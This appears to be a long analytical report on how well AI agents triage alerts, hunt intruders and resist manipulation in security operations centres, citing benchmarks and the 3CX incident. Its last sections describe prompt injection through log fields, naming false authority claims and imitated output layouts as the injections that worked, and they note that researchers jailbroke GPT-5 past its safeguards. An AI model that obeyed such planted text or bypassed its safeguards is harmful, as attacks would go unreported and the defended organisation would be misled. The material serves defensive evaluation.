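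In the running example, where 10 of 10,000 alerts are real, the odds that an unexamined alert is real are 1 to 999, which is almost at the threshold. Even weak evidence could therefore justify closing or escalating it, but an uninformative search could not.

### The clean scan at 3CX

People also mistake an uninformative check for a reassuring one. In March 2023 intruders hid malware in the desktop app of 3CX, a maker of internet telephone software. Elastic thought the malicious components had probably reached users through the app's normal updates. 3CX had more than 600,000 customers, according to Ars Technica's *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action*.

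Security software detected the malware quickly. SentinelOne, which makes endpoint software, saw a spike in alerts about the behaviour of 3CX's app from 22 March, and its product quarantined the installers by default. Customers began asking about the alerts on 3CX's forum the same day. Kowatek's *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious, but took no action* describes a user who decided that a glitch in SentinelOne's product had caused a false positive. The exceptions it describes let the app run and so removed protection that had been working.

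3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, told The Register that the company checked the warnings by testing its app on VirusTotal, a website that runs a file through many antivirus engines. According to Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023), he said that the site cleared the app, so 3CX considered the alert a false positive, and that a second check a few days later gave the same result. He was more self-critical in CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*, saying that 3CX "didn’t take it that seriously" because security products flagged internet telephone apps quite often.

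On 29 March CrowdStrike saw the app, which had a valid digital signature, contacting servers the intruders controlled and installing more malware. In a few cases the intruders were also operating machines by hand. NCSC Ireland's *3CX Supply Chain Compromise*, a government alert, warned that the malware collected system information and passwords stored in browsers, and advised organisations to remove the app.

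ITPro's *3CX CEO suggests state-sponsored hackers behind supply chain malware attack* reports a forum post in which Galea said 3CX had learned of the issue on the evening of 29 March. That date fits CrowdStrike's findings, but the first warnings had appeared on 3CX's own forum a week earlier. Galea's remarks about VirusTotal also imply that 3CX knew about the alerts before 29 March.

SentinelOne's alerts concerned what the app did when it ran, while 3CX's check examined the file. Antivirus engines are good at recognising known malware but often miss new malware, especially inside a signed program from a known company. A clean scan was therefore likely whether or not intruders had compromised the app. The second scan added little because it repeated the same kind of test.

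The history of false alarms was a legitimate reason to doubt SentinelOne, but 3CX had to weigh it against the number of customers at risk. If a proper analysis of the app's behaviour cost $5,000 and could prevent $50 million in losses, it would be worthwhile if the chance that the alert was real exceeded 1 in 10,000. No AI agent took part in this decision, but an agent that looked up the file's reputation would have received the same clean result. Whether it then dismissed the alert would depend on how much weight its instructions or training led it to give that result.

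### When the model receives the evidence

Two other benchmarks suggest that models miss fewer attacks when somebody else has gathered the relevant logs. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) presents SIABench, which includes 135 alerts from two public collections of network traffic. The model receives each alert with a recording of about 10,000 packets, which it can examine with security tools, and then decides whether the alert is a true or false positive.

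| Model | Attack alerts missed, out of 55 | Benign alerts called attacks, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 34 |

GPT-5's miss rate was 5 per cent, but it was measured on only 55 alerts, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 15 per cent. GPT-5 also classified all 80 benign alerts correctly, but a model that wrongly flagged 3 per cent of benign alerts would have about a 9 per cent chance of doing the same. In the running example, such a model would send analysts 300 needless cases a day, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of 7 in 80 would produce about 870.

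GPT-5 triggered policy-violation errors on some of SIABench's scenarios. The researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt meant to bypass a model's safeguards, to get it to complete them. A working centre would need a different solution. Its software would also have to escalate any alert the model refused to investigate, since treating the refusal as a dismissal would close the alert without any investigation.

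The other benchmark, AuditBench, uses operating-system logs instead of network traffic. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 10 attacks and 15 periods of benign activity. Their software converted the logs to a compact form, cut them into chunks of 400 lines and asked the model whether each chunk contained an attack. Four of the five models caught all 10 attacks, while GPT-5 mini caught seven.

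The scoring makes those results look better than they are. A model got credit for an attack if it flagged any chunk from that attack's logs, and most attacks had several chunks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each flagged about 80 per cent of the benign chunks. Flagging 80 per cent of chunks at random would have caught 9.8 of the 10 attacks on average, so the two models' perfect scores are almost no evidence that they can recognise an attack. GPT-5 flagged 9 per cent of benign chunks. Random flagging at that rate would have caught about four attacks, so GPT-5's perfect score is real evidence that it can recognise one.

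The format of the logs also affected which attacks the models missed. The researchers could also test three of the attacks with the logs in their original form. GPT-5 mini missed all three in the compact form and caught all three in the original. GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick caught all three in the compact form but only two in the original. Three attacks are too few to show which format is better, but the results suggest that a centre should repeat its tests on known attacks whenever it changes how its software prepares logs, even if it keeps the same model.

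Anand and colleagues concluded that models tend to be too suspicious, while the agents in ALERT-BENCH were not suspicious enough. The two findings are compatible. In AuditBench a model reads hundreds of log lines and can usually find something odd, such as a scheduled task named "clear_logs". An ALERT-BENCH agent whose searches return nothing has no odd details to explain. The amount of evidence may therefore influence the model's verdict as much as the quality of the evidence. But the benchmarks also differ in models, instructions and attacks, and nobody has run the same model on the same alerts with and without the search.

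### How far the 40 per cent applies elsewhere

GPT-4.1 was more than a year old when Tsegai and colleagues published, and newer models may do better. SIABench has some indirect evidence for this from a separate set of 25 longer investigations with 229 questions. GPT-4o failed on 45 per cent of the questions and gave up on 26 per cent, often after four or five unsuccessful attempts. GPT-5 failed on 19 per cent and gave up on less than 1 per cent. A model that keeps trying after a failed search should be less likely to close an alert because of an empty result.

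But persistence didn't make the newer models reliable. Most of GPT-5's remaining failures were confident wrong answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model in the test, answered every question correctly in only 8 of the 25 investigations. Jajodia and colleagues found that one early mistake often led to wrong answers on the questions that depended on it. In triage, a wrong first search could mislead an agent in the same way.

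The choice of model can also matter more than its size. When Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA with five open-weight models, the miss rate ranged from zero to 91 per cent. A model with 9 billion parameters missed 7 per cent of attack alerts, while one with 120 billion missed 39 per cent. A centre therefore can't assume that a published miss rate applies to a different model, even when the triage software is the same.

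ALERT-BENCH compares the five methods on recordings of a single attack on a single network, so its 225 attack alerts are not 225 independent tests. If an agent mishandles one rejected web request, it will probably mishandle many others like it. The agents also lacked information that a working centre might supply, such as employees' jobs, approved maintenance or the outcomes of earlier cases. Elastic's pipeline, for example, collects much of this before its agents start.

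A busy analyst might also defend some of the dismissals that ALERT-BENCH counts as misses. Strangers scan public websites all the time, and analysts rarely need to act on a scan. In this recording, however, the scans were part of an attack in which the intruder later gained administrator rights.

Most centres would care more about those later stages. Direct-Prompt's published counts imply that it caught 133 of the 220 alerts from the two website scans but only one of the five from scanning services and gaining administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to estimate a miss rate. The attack in the second recording includes later stages such as password cracking, remote commands and data theft, but the researchers report results on it only for AIDA, which missed one of the 20 attack alerts. The comparison therefore gives little idea of how often the five methods would close an alert about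 an intruder who was already inside.

Attack alerts are also much more common in ALERT-BENCH (18 per cent) than in the running example (0.1 per cent). An agent that judges one alert at a time doesn't see this percentage, so the difference need not change its miss rate directly, but it may change what the agent's searches find. A noisy scan leaves hundreds of records related to each of its alerts, while a careful intruder may leave only a few. If empty searches cause misses, agents could miss a larger share of quiet attacks than of the noisy ones in this test.

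### Why a centre may not notice

Direct-Prompt would look excellent on the hypothetical day of 10,000 alerts. With a miss rate of 40.4 per cent, it would catch about 6 of the 10 attack alerts and close the other 4. In ALERT-BENCH it wrongly escalated only about one benign alert in a thousand, which would mean about 10 here. Analysts would therefore receive about 16 cases that day, 6 of them real, whereas the team in the earlier table had to read 100 cases to find 8 real ones.

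The agent would close 9,984 alerts, and 9,980 of those closures (99.96 per cent) would be correct. In ALERT-BENCH, only 92 per cent of the agent's closures were correct, because attacks were much more common. A vendor could truthfully advertise the higher figure to a customer with few attacks, although the agent would miss the same share of attacks as it did in ALERT-BENCH.

| Attack alerts missed | Missed per day, out of 10 | Closures that are correct |
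|---|---|---|
| 5% (GPT-5 in SIABench) | 0.5 | 99.99% |
| 40.4% (Direct-Prompt) | 4 | 99.96% |
| 70.2% (Chain-of-Verification) | 7 | 99.93% |
| 100% | 10 | 99.90% |

The last column assumes 10 needless escalations a day throughout. If an update doubled the agent's miss rate, the share of correct closures would fall by only 0.04 percentage points, and analysts would have slightly less work.

An intrusion may set off several alerts, which gives the agent more than one chance to catch it. If each alert had an independent 40.4 per cent chance of dismissal, an intruder who set off three would escape notice 6.6 per cent of the time, and one who set off five about 1 per cent of the time. Real errors are not fully independent, because an agent that searches the wrong period or field for one alert may repeat the mistake for the next, and similar alerts from a quiet intruder may all lead to the same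 empty results.

Missed attacks are difficult to study even in a benchmark, where the answers are known. Anand and colleagues analysed false positives in detail because each one contains a specific claim to examine, whereas a model that misses an attack often produces no output about it. A deployed triage agent usually records why it closed an alert, but the recorded reason describes a harmless event, so nobody has cause to reopen the alert.

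The centre may later learn of the intrusion in some other way. If that takes 14 days, the median dwell time Mandiant reports, the agent would by then have closed about 140,000 more alerts. Investigators would have to connect the intrusion to an alert the agent closed before they could count it as the agent's mistake. They might never make that connection if they traced only the machines and accounts involved.

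The mistaken verdict on 3CX became known within a week because the same malware was running at many organisations, and companies such as CrowdStrike could observe it at several of them. If an intruder targets only one company and that company's agent closes the alert, there may be no outside observer to notice the mistake.

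## How well do AI agents find intruders that no alert has flagged?

AI agents that search raw logs with no alert or question to start from have so far missed most of what intruders did. In the hardest published test, the best model flagged fewer than 4 per cent of the malicious events. Agents find much more when somebody gives them a lead, but their reports still leave out more than half of the intrusion.

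A triage agent judges a particular alert, while a hunting agent searches logs that may contain thousands of malicious events or none. Two records that look suspicious only in combination may be days apart, and the agent gets no signal when it has found everything.

### One hypothesis, five queries

Suppose the centre had no rule for Office programs that start scripts, so the download on the finance clerk's laptop raised no alert. Eleven days later, a hunter tests the hypothesis that somebody has stolen an administrator's password.

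| Query | Result | What the hunter does next |
|---|---|---|
| Which administrator accounts signed in this week to machines they hadn't used in the past 90 days? | 212 sign-ins by nine accounts | Sets aside eight accounts whose owners are replacing servers, and follows the ninth, which reached 14 machines at night |
| Where did the ninth account sign in from? | The finance clerk's laptop | Examines the laptop, because no administrator works on it |
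| Which programs ran on the laptop in the past month? | Thousands of records, including one of Word starting PowerShell | Notes the internet address that PowerShell contacted |
| Which other machines contacted that address? | Two more laptops | Looks for accounts used on them |
| Which accounts signed in from those two laptops? | A second administrator's account | Repeats the search for that account |

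Each query depends on a name or address from an earlier result. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) likewise describes hunting as a sequence of tasks, each of which uses the output of the one before. An early mistake can therefore ruin the rest of the hunt. If the third query had covered only the past week, it would have missed the Word document, and the hunter would not have found the address that led to the other two laptops.

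The hunter also can't tell when to stop, because the intruder may have used a second address on other machines, and none of these queries would reveal it.

### A test without a starting point

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tested agents on threat hunts built from recordings of 106 real attack procedures. Software combined the recordings into longer campaigns, shifted their timestamps and disguised identifying names. The agent received a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records, searched it with SQL queries, and had to submit the exact timestamp of each malicious event. The answer key came from Sigma rules, which are detection rules in a widely used open format.

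Chona and colleagues ran five models on 26 attack campaigns. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, flagging 3.8 per cent of malicious events on average, and no model found every malicious event in any run. As a minimum for unsupervised use, the researchers required an agent to find at least half of the malicious events in every tactic, the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue's term for an attacker's aim, such as stealing passwords. Opus 4.6 reached that level in 5 of 13 tactics, while GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5 reached it in none.

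A larger round of testing covered 11 models in more than 880 runs, with up to 50 queries per hunt. None of the models passed, according to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*.

| Model | Malicious events flagged | Coverage score | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.49% | 0.46 | $17.98 |
| GPT-5 | 2.24% | 0.17 | $1.07 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.44% | – | $0.19 |

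The 11 models also included Claude Opus 4.7, according to MSSP Alert's *New Simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of AI models*, but the older Opus 4.6 came first.

Opus 4.6 found about three times as many events as Gemini 3 Flash but cost about 95 times as much. The running example's 10 million daily events would fill about 95 databases of the benchmark's average size. Hunting through them all once a day would cost about $1,700 with Opus 4.6 and $18 with Gemini 3 Flash. Splitting the logs this way would spread related clues across databases, so the agents might find even less.

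Simbian, the company behind the benchmark, sells AI agents for security operations centres, including agents for threat hunting, so it benefits when language models fail on their own. Kumar, its founder and chief executive, told SecurityBrief that models need a "sophisticated harness", meaning the software around them, and that Simbian had reached 95 per cent accuracy in customers' environments with some of these techniques. CIO Influence reports that the models in the test had only a simple loop of reasoning and searching.

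The argument for better software is plausible, since changes to the software and instructions around GPT-4.1 greatly reduced its misses in triage. But an accuracy figure is weak evidence for that argument when attacks are rare. The benchmark score of Simbian's own product would be more informative.

### Does missing most events mean missing the intruder?

A hunter may need only one malicious event to discover an intrusion. If an agent had an independent 3.8 per cent chance of flagging each of *n* malicious events, its chance of flagging at least one would be:

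1 − (1 − 0.038)ⁿ

That gives a 37 per cent chance of flagging at least one event in an intrusion with 12 events, and an 86 per cent chance in one with 50. Real misses are not independent, but the share of events flagged still clearly understates how often an agent would notice something was wrong.

Repeated events can also distort the score. Suppose a campaign leaves 1,000 malicious events, 960 from one noisy scan and 40 from quieter methods. An agent that flagged 18 of the 960 and 20 of the 40 would find 3.8 per cent of all events but half of the quiet ones. Something similar may explain how Opus 4.6 flagged 4.49 per cent of events but got a coverage score of 0.46, which appears to be an average across tactics.

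Requiring exact timestamps makes the test even stricter. An agent that identified the right program on the right machine but gave the timestamp of a neighbouring record would presumably get no credit, even though an analyst could easily find the attack from its answer.

Other features of the benchmark could make agents look better than they are. The published results omit how many harmless events the agents flagged, and an analyst would gain little from one correct flag among hundreds of wrong ones. Because the benchmark uses Sigma rules, a SIEM with the right rules switched on could also have flagged many of the events in the answer key. Hunting is most valuable for events that no rule matches, and agents may find those harder.

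In the running example, 2 of the 12 daily malicious events raise no alert. An agent that flagged 3.8 per cent of such events would find one about every 13 days.

After noticing an intrusion, the security team still has to establish how far it extends. Missing the 900th event of a scan does no harm, but an agent that misses the only record of a second stolen account could leave the intruder with access. Four models found fewer than half the events in every tactic, which suggests that they missed more than repetitions.

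### Missing, never retrieved or left out of the report

*APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores attack actions instead of individual events, so repeated records of the same action don't inflate the total. It contains 56 intrusions reconstructed from published reports and surrounded with normal activity. Fewer than 0.07 per cent of the 16.4 million log records belong to the attacks. The main tests of 11 models used ten of the intrusions.

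Each agent began its hunt with three unverified leads, one from the intrusion and two from harmless activity, and had to run the queries supplied with them before choosing its own. In a scenario based on the espionage group APT27, an agent started from a web request and found a later request for a file called error2.aspx. It identified the web-server process that had created the file, followed that process to other programs, and matched one program's outgoing traffic to an encrypted connection.

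Proving an action often takes several records. One record may show that process 4182 created a file, but a second is needed to identify the program running as process 4182. With complete logs, 70 per cent of the provable actions required at least two records. Wang and colleagues therefore counted an action as recoverable only if the logs contained enough records to prove it. They then checked whether the agent's searches returned those records and whether its report cited them.

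On average, the agents retrieved enough evidence for 44.3 per cent of recoverable actions, but their citations supported only 25.0 per cent. The shares below also include actions that the available logs could not prove, and some columns don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| What happened to the evidence | Average of 11 models | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| The logs did not contain enough of it | 18% | 18% | 18% |
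| The agent never retrieved it | 46% | 24% | 20% |
| The agent retrieved it but did not cite it | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| The report cited it | 20% | 34% | 39% |

Better models mainly improved the search for evidence. With complete logs, the supplied queries alone returned enough evidence for 16.4 per cent of recoverable actions. GPT-6 Astra's investigations raised this to 80.3 per cent, while MiniMax-M2.5's did not raise it.

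Even GPT-6 Astra left about a third of the evidence it retrieved out of its report. It may have missed some of this evidence, because a record counted as retrieved even if the model saw only a shortened preview. The strict scoring also explains some of the gap. GPT-5.5's coverage rose from 41.4 to 50.7 per cent when the researchers gave credit for citing any one relevant record. An analyst could often use such a partial clue, but would have to repeat some of the agent's searches to confirm it.

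The software around a model can affect how much evidence reaches the report. With the same MiniMax-M3 model, OpenAI's Codex software retrieved evidence for 42.8 per cent of recoverable actions and cited 69.0 per cent of what it retrieved. A simpler program, Ref-ReAct, retrieved evidence for 36.5 per cent but cited 88.6 per cent of it, so its reports covered slightly more of the intrusion. The difference in coverage is too small to show that Ref-ReAct is better, but the amount of retrieved evidence left uncited suggests a centre could gain from checking an agent's report against its search results.

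Finding part of an intrusion was much easier than finding all of it. In cases with at least three recoverable actions, GPT-6 Astra cited sufficient evidence for at least one action 95 per cent of the time and for at least half of them 44 per cent of the time, but never for all of them. An analyst reading one of its reports would usually learn that there had been an intrusion, but could not safely assume that cleaning the machines named in the report would remove the intruder.

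Among models released since June 2026, hunting or investigation results were found only for the GPT-5.6 models and GPT-6 Astra, and none for Claude or Gemini. APTInvestBench includes no Claude or Gemini models of any date. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra cited evidence for 27.7 and 29.9 per cent of recoverable actions, compared with 41.4 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.5. No Cyber Defense Benchmark results were found for GPT-6 Astra, so it is not yet known how much it would improve on 3.8 per cent without leads.

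### When the logs are incomplete

Wang and colleagues tested the same intrusions with different logs removed. Complete logs contained proof of 97 per cent of the attack actions, compared with 85 per cent for endpoint logs alone and 37 per cent for network logs alone. A centre may have only network logs for devices that can't run endpoint software, and a better model cannot recover the remaining 63 per cent from those logs.

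Short retention had a similar effect. When the researchers kept endpoint records for 8 hours, network and application records for 6, and records from the edge of the network for 4, the logs contained proof of only 65 per cent of the actions. Most centres keep logs for much longer, but some intrusions, such as those using the BRICKSTORM backdoor, also last much longer than these simulations.

Missing logs can also lead an agent to overlook evidence that is still available. In the APT27 scenario, one agent with complete logs found the endpoint records showing which process had created error2.aspx. When the researchers removed the network logs, the agent searched for web-access logs that no longer existed and never retrieved the endpoint records, which were still available. The agent had a list of the available log sources, so checking each planned query against that list might have prevented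 the mistake.

A similar overall score can hide such changes. Among actions with proof in both sets of logs, average citation coverage fell only from 27.5 to 25.9 per cent when agents had endpoint logs alone. But the new reports no longer supported 35.5 per cent of the actions that the earlier reports had covered, and covered others instead. Agents may take different steps on each run, so some of this turnover would probably have occurred with identical logs. Even so, the security team can't easily predict what a report will omit.

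Incomplete logs make a hunt that finds nothing less reassuring. If an agent is looking for one attack action and never invents evidence, then:

P(finds nothing | action took place) = 1 − (share of actions the logs can prove × share of those the agent retrieves)

GPT-6 Astra retrieved evidence for 80 per cent of recoverable actions with complete logs and 78 per cent with network logs alone. Finding nothing would reduce the odds that an action took place to about 22 per cent of their earlier value with complete logs, but only to about 71 per cent with network logs. These estimates are rough, because the shares used to calculate them come from slightly different sets of cases. They probably also overstate how well the agent would hunt without a lead, because a lead from the real intrusion helped it find the evidence.

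### How questions and alerts help

Agents score much higher when the question specifies what to find. For *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2026) simulated eight attacks on a fictional company and collected its records in 57 database tables. They linked each alert to the users, machines and addresses in it, then had a language model write questions that started from one alert and asked for a detail connected to another. For example, an agent might have to use a user's name from the first alert to find a message, then the message to find an account number.

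A correct final answer earns a reward of 1. An incorrect answer can earn 0.4 for the last intermediate step, 0.16 for the one before it, and so on. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average reward, 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.582. These averages include partial credit, so they aren't the percentage of questions answered correctly. In earlier tests reported by SC Media, GPT-5 led with 56.2 per cent, so the best published score has risen only modestly since.

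GPT-5 took both tests, and flagged only 2.24 per cent of malicious events in the Cyber Defense Benchmark. The logs and scoring differ too much to attribute the whole gap to guidance, but the other test's questions clearly remove much of the difficulty. Each question establishes that there is something to find, describes it, often gives a rough time for it, and has a definite answer at which the agent can stop.

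Wu and colleagues also varied whether GPT-4o could use existing alerts, raw logs or both. Its reward was 0.260 with both, 0.213 with raw logs alone, and 0.459 with alerts alone. The alerts-only score is high partly because the researchers built the questions from the alert tables. The drop from 0.260 to 0.213 when alerts were removed is more relevant to hunting, but even then the agent had a specific question to answer. Microsoft, whose researchers helped build the benchmark, uses it to evaluate AI features in its own security products (Microsoft, 2025). A high score would be better evidence that a product can answer an analyst's questions than that it can hunt unattended.

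Agents also rely on alerts when investigating a machine known to be compromised. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models copies of disks from ten compromised machines, along with alerts and scan results from security software. The agents reliably found problems that the alerts exposed, but struggled to find others by searching the disk. On average, they earned 75.4 per cent of the detection score for identifying the intrusion, but 58.8 per cent for finding the mechanisms that would let the intruder return. A team that relied on an agent's findings might therefore remove the visible malware but leave the intruder a way back in.

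Narrowing the search in stages may help when there is no alert. *HIDBench* (2026), a test of intrusion detection on individual machines, reports that harmless events still obscure the malicious ones after software has narrowed the logs to a period around the attack. Models became significantly more accurate when they first picked out a small set of strong evidence, such as suspicious commands, and then used it to judge the other events. In a hunt, this would work only if the intruder left strong evidence and the model found it in the first step.

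### Stopping too soon

Some models in the Cyber Defense Benchmark stopped making progress before using all 50 of their queries because they treated the task as complete. Black Hat MEA reports this from Simbian's own page, but doesn't say how many models did so or how many queries they left unused. Like a triage agent that closes an alert after an empty search, a hunting agent that stops early assumes that what it hasn't found isn't on the network.

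Raising the token limit alone may not help agents find more intruders. Agents in APTInvestBench could write up to 50,000 tokens per investigation, but GPT-6 Astra typically wrote about 9,800. When the researchers raised the limit to a million tokens for MiniMax-M3, its typical output rose only from 26,000 to 27,100.

The agents didn't always stop after the last query that completed the evidence for a new action. In investigations where they retrieved evidence for some but not all of the recoverable actions, GPT-6 Astra typically ran 14 more queries after that point and MiniMax-M3 ran 27. Some of these queries may have usefully checked earlier findings, but an agent given a larger budget can use it up by searching the same part of the logs again without learning anything new.

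Wu and colleagues similarly found that rewards rose sharply as they increased the limit from 5 to 15 steps, then levelled off between 15 and 25. Letting GPT-4o try again after a failure helped much more, raising its reward from 0.354 on one attempt to 0.563 with up to three. But the software used the answer key to decide when another attempt was necessary. Hunters have no answer key, so a centre could not reproduce that gain simply by running an agent three times.

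A centre can get a rough idea of what remains by comparing two independent hunts, much as ecologists estimate animal populations from repeated captures. If one hunt confirms *a* malicious actions, the other confirms *b*, and *m* appear in both, then:

estimated total = *a* × *b* ÷ *m*

If one hunt confirms 12 intruder actions and the other confirms 10, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 20. Together the hunts have found 16, so about 4 probably remain. The estimate will be too low if both agents miss the same hard-to-detect methods, as two copies of one model probably would. It also can't be calculated when neither hunt finds anything. In that case the centre can only check which log sources, periods and attack methods the agents searched, and have them search the ones they skipped.

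## Can an intruder influence the agent through the logs it reads?

An intruder can influence an AI agent through the logs it reads, because many log fields contain text that the intruder chose. The intruder can use this text to deliberately cause the kinds of misses described so far, such as getting an attack labelled harmless, and may also get the agent to use its tools against the organisation. Researchers have done both in tests. Some real malware now contains text aimed at AI analysts, although its discoverers did not report that it had fooled any.

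### Evidence and instructions in one text

In the example of the finance clerk's laptop, the EDR software recorded the time, the machine and the fact that Word had started PowerShell. The same records contain the document's name, the command PowerShell ran and the internet address it contacted, all of which the intruder chose. Outsiders supply even more of the text in a public web server's logs, which record the page addresses that visitors request. The log entry for a failed login can include whatever the visitor typed as a username.

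A detection rule only compares log text with a pattern, but a language model reads it in the same context as the centre's own instructions and has to infer from wording and layout which parts to follow. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in data the model will read, so that the model treats it as an instruction.

A security operations centre routinely collects text written by attackers, whereas an attacker who plants an injection in a web page or document has to wait for the model to retrieve it. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out that a single web request can carry both an attack and text meant to hide it. The sender needs no account on the network. Blocking the request may not keep the text out of the logs, since firewalls often log what they block.

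In *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster from the DEF CON 34 security conference, Seymour writes that an intruder might hide an attack, send analysts on a decoy investigation, prevent the agent from reaching any conclusion, or direct its tools.

*Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, from the managed security provider LevelBlue, shows how a decoy could work. In 2025 a LevelBlue consultant had three unnamed models summarise log entries that contained injected text. All three summaries gave a false source address, and one also attributed a failed login to a payroll computer when it had come from another machine. An analyst who believed that summary might isolate the payroll computer while the real attack continued elsewhere. These were single examples, so they don't show how often the method works.

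Decoys can also use up analysts' time. In the running example, 200 convincing decoys would add 100 hours a day to the 50 that the escalated alerts already take.

### Forty-eight tests on one small model

Pandey and Bhujang measured success rates with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They tested 48 conditions, combining three tasks (labelling each log entry, summarising it or recommending a response) with four kinds of injection and four levels of defence. For each condition they generated 200 log entries, of which 120 recorded attacks, and added injected text to one field of each attack entry.

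An injection counted as successful if the model labelled an attack benign, wrote a summary that accepted the injected text or left out the attack, or recommended no action. Crude commands to mark the attack benign never changed a label. Text made to look like encoded data failed in every condition. False claims of authority, which appeared to come from the centre's own staff, worked much better. With the weakest defence, the model labelled about 82 of these 120 malicious entries (68 per cent) benign. Text that imitated the layout of trusted output corrupted 96 per cent of summaries.

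The failed injections also serve as a control. GPT-4o mini labelled none of the attacks benign when the injection was crude, so it could detect the attacks. The false claims of authority must therefore have caused nearly all the mistakes it made when the injections included them.

The table gives the average success rate for all the injections, followed by the rate for the most successful kind in each task.

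| Defence | Average, all injections | Labels, best injection | Summaries, best injection | Recommended responses, best injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Fields marked as untrusted data | 17.3% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Marked fields and a keyword filter | 13.2% | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Marked fields and restricted output | 11.8% | 33% | 38% | 20% |

The overall average, on which restricted output looks strongest, includes two kinds of injection that mostly failed. An intruder who learned which kind worked would stop using the others. For the most successful injection on each task, average success falls from 68 per cent without defences to 30 per cent with restricted output and 26 per cent with the keyword filter. With 120 malicious entries per condition, the difference between the two defences is too small to rank them.

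Summaries were the most vulnerable because the model had to decide what to mention as well as what to conclude. When the imitated layout succeeded without defences, the model left out the attack, described it mildly or concluded that nobody needed to act. It never gave an explicit benign label in these summaries. Software that checked summaries for benign labels would have missed nearly every successful manipulation.

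Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst based on earlier research. It predicted that crude commands would hide 92 per cent of attacks when labelling was undefended, but the real model missed none under the same conditions. A centre that tests its agent only with crude commands could therefore wrongly conclude that the agent resists injection.

If intruders added false claims of authority to all 10 attack alerts in the running example, GPT-4o mini with no defences would label about 7 of them benign. Restricting its output would reduce that to about 3. In either case, the share of correct closures would barely change, as with the agents' own misses.

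### Why other tests give different rates

Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, report a much higher attack success rate without defences but a similar one with them. Their benchmark, LogInject, contains 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 include injected text. Attacks on three production models succeeded 83.4 per cent of the time on average, with a maximum of 88.2 per cent. Combining input filtering, stricter instructions and output checks cut the success rate by 90.4 per cent, to 8.4 per cent. That result is closer to a 90.4 per cent reduction from the maximum, which would leave 8.5 per cent, than from the average, which would leave 8.0 per cent.

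Some LogInject attacks were meant to create false alarms, extract information or take over the model's output, which may be easier than hiding an attack. The gap between 83.4 and 26.6 per cent therefore doesn't show that the production models were easier to fool than GPT-4o mini. *The blind sentinel*, a self-published report by the Emerging Evaluations Project, found a success rate of only 16.1 per cent in 2,250 runs of a log summariser on five open-source models. Each average depends on which attacks the researchers chose, so none predicts how often an intruder would succeed at a working centre.

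GPT-4o mini was also nearly two years old when Pandey and Bhujang published in May 2026, and many centres would use a stronger model. Pandey and Bhujang generated their log entries from templates, but real logging systems shorten fields and change their format, which could break an injection or help it. In their abstract, Karanjai and colleagues call their models "production" models but don't name them or say where the logs came from. Their results may apply to newer models and real logs, but the abstract gives too little detail to confirm this.

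Models can differ widely in how often they run commands planted in the same logs. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested eight models as debugging agents, which read cloud logs and can run commands to fix faults. Shah planted commands in 32 log extracts and tested each model five times on each extract. Llama 3.3 70B ran the planted command word for word in 86.2 per cent of trials, GPT-4o in 52.5 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

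Claude Sonnet 4.6 never carried out the planted instruction exactly, but in 19.4 per cent of the same trials it ran some other command that Shah's software classed as dangerous. It ran no such command in its 50 trials on harmless logs, so the planted text may have influenced it. Recognising an injection wasn't enough to prevent this, since the model had identified the injection in 71.9 per cent of trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro once recognised a planted command as suspicious, removed the part that would have sent data to an outsider, and ran the rest.

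Newer models seem much harder to fool, at least in general tests. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results that Anthropic published for its own model and its competitors'. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 5, 20.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9 per cent against GPT-5.6 Luna, a less capable variant. A centre that chooses a weaker model to save money on alert triage may give up much of its resistance to injection.

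The number of attempts matters because sending another request costs an intruder almost nothing. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, 15 of them would succeed with a probability of:

1 − (1 − 0.031)¹⁵ = 38 per cent

The measured 20.0 per cent is lower, which suggests that in some situations every attempt fails, but it is still more than six times the single-attempt rate. Repetition helps an intruder who needs to take over an agent only once, but it is less useful to one who wants to stay hidden, because each failed attempt leaves text in the logs that no honest visitor would have written.

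These tests did not use security logs, and resistance in one setting may not carry over to another. VentureBeat reports that rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 varied about tenfold between settings such as coding and web browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. Schneier thinks that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

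### Real malware and staged attacks

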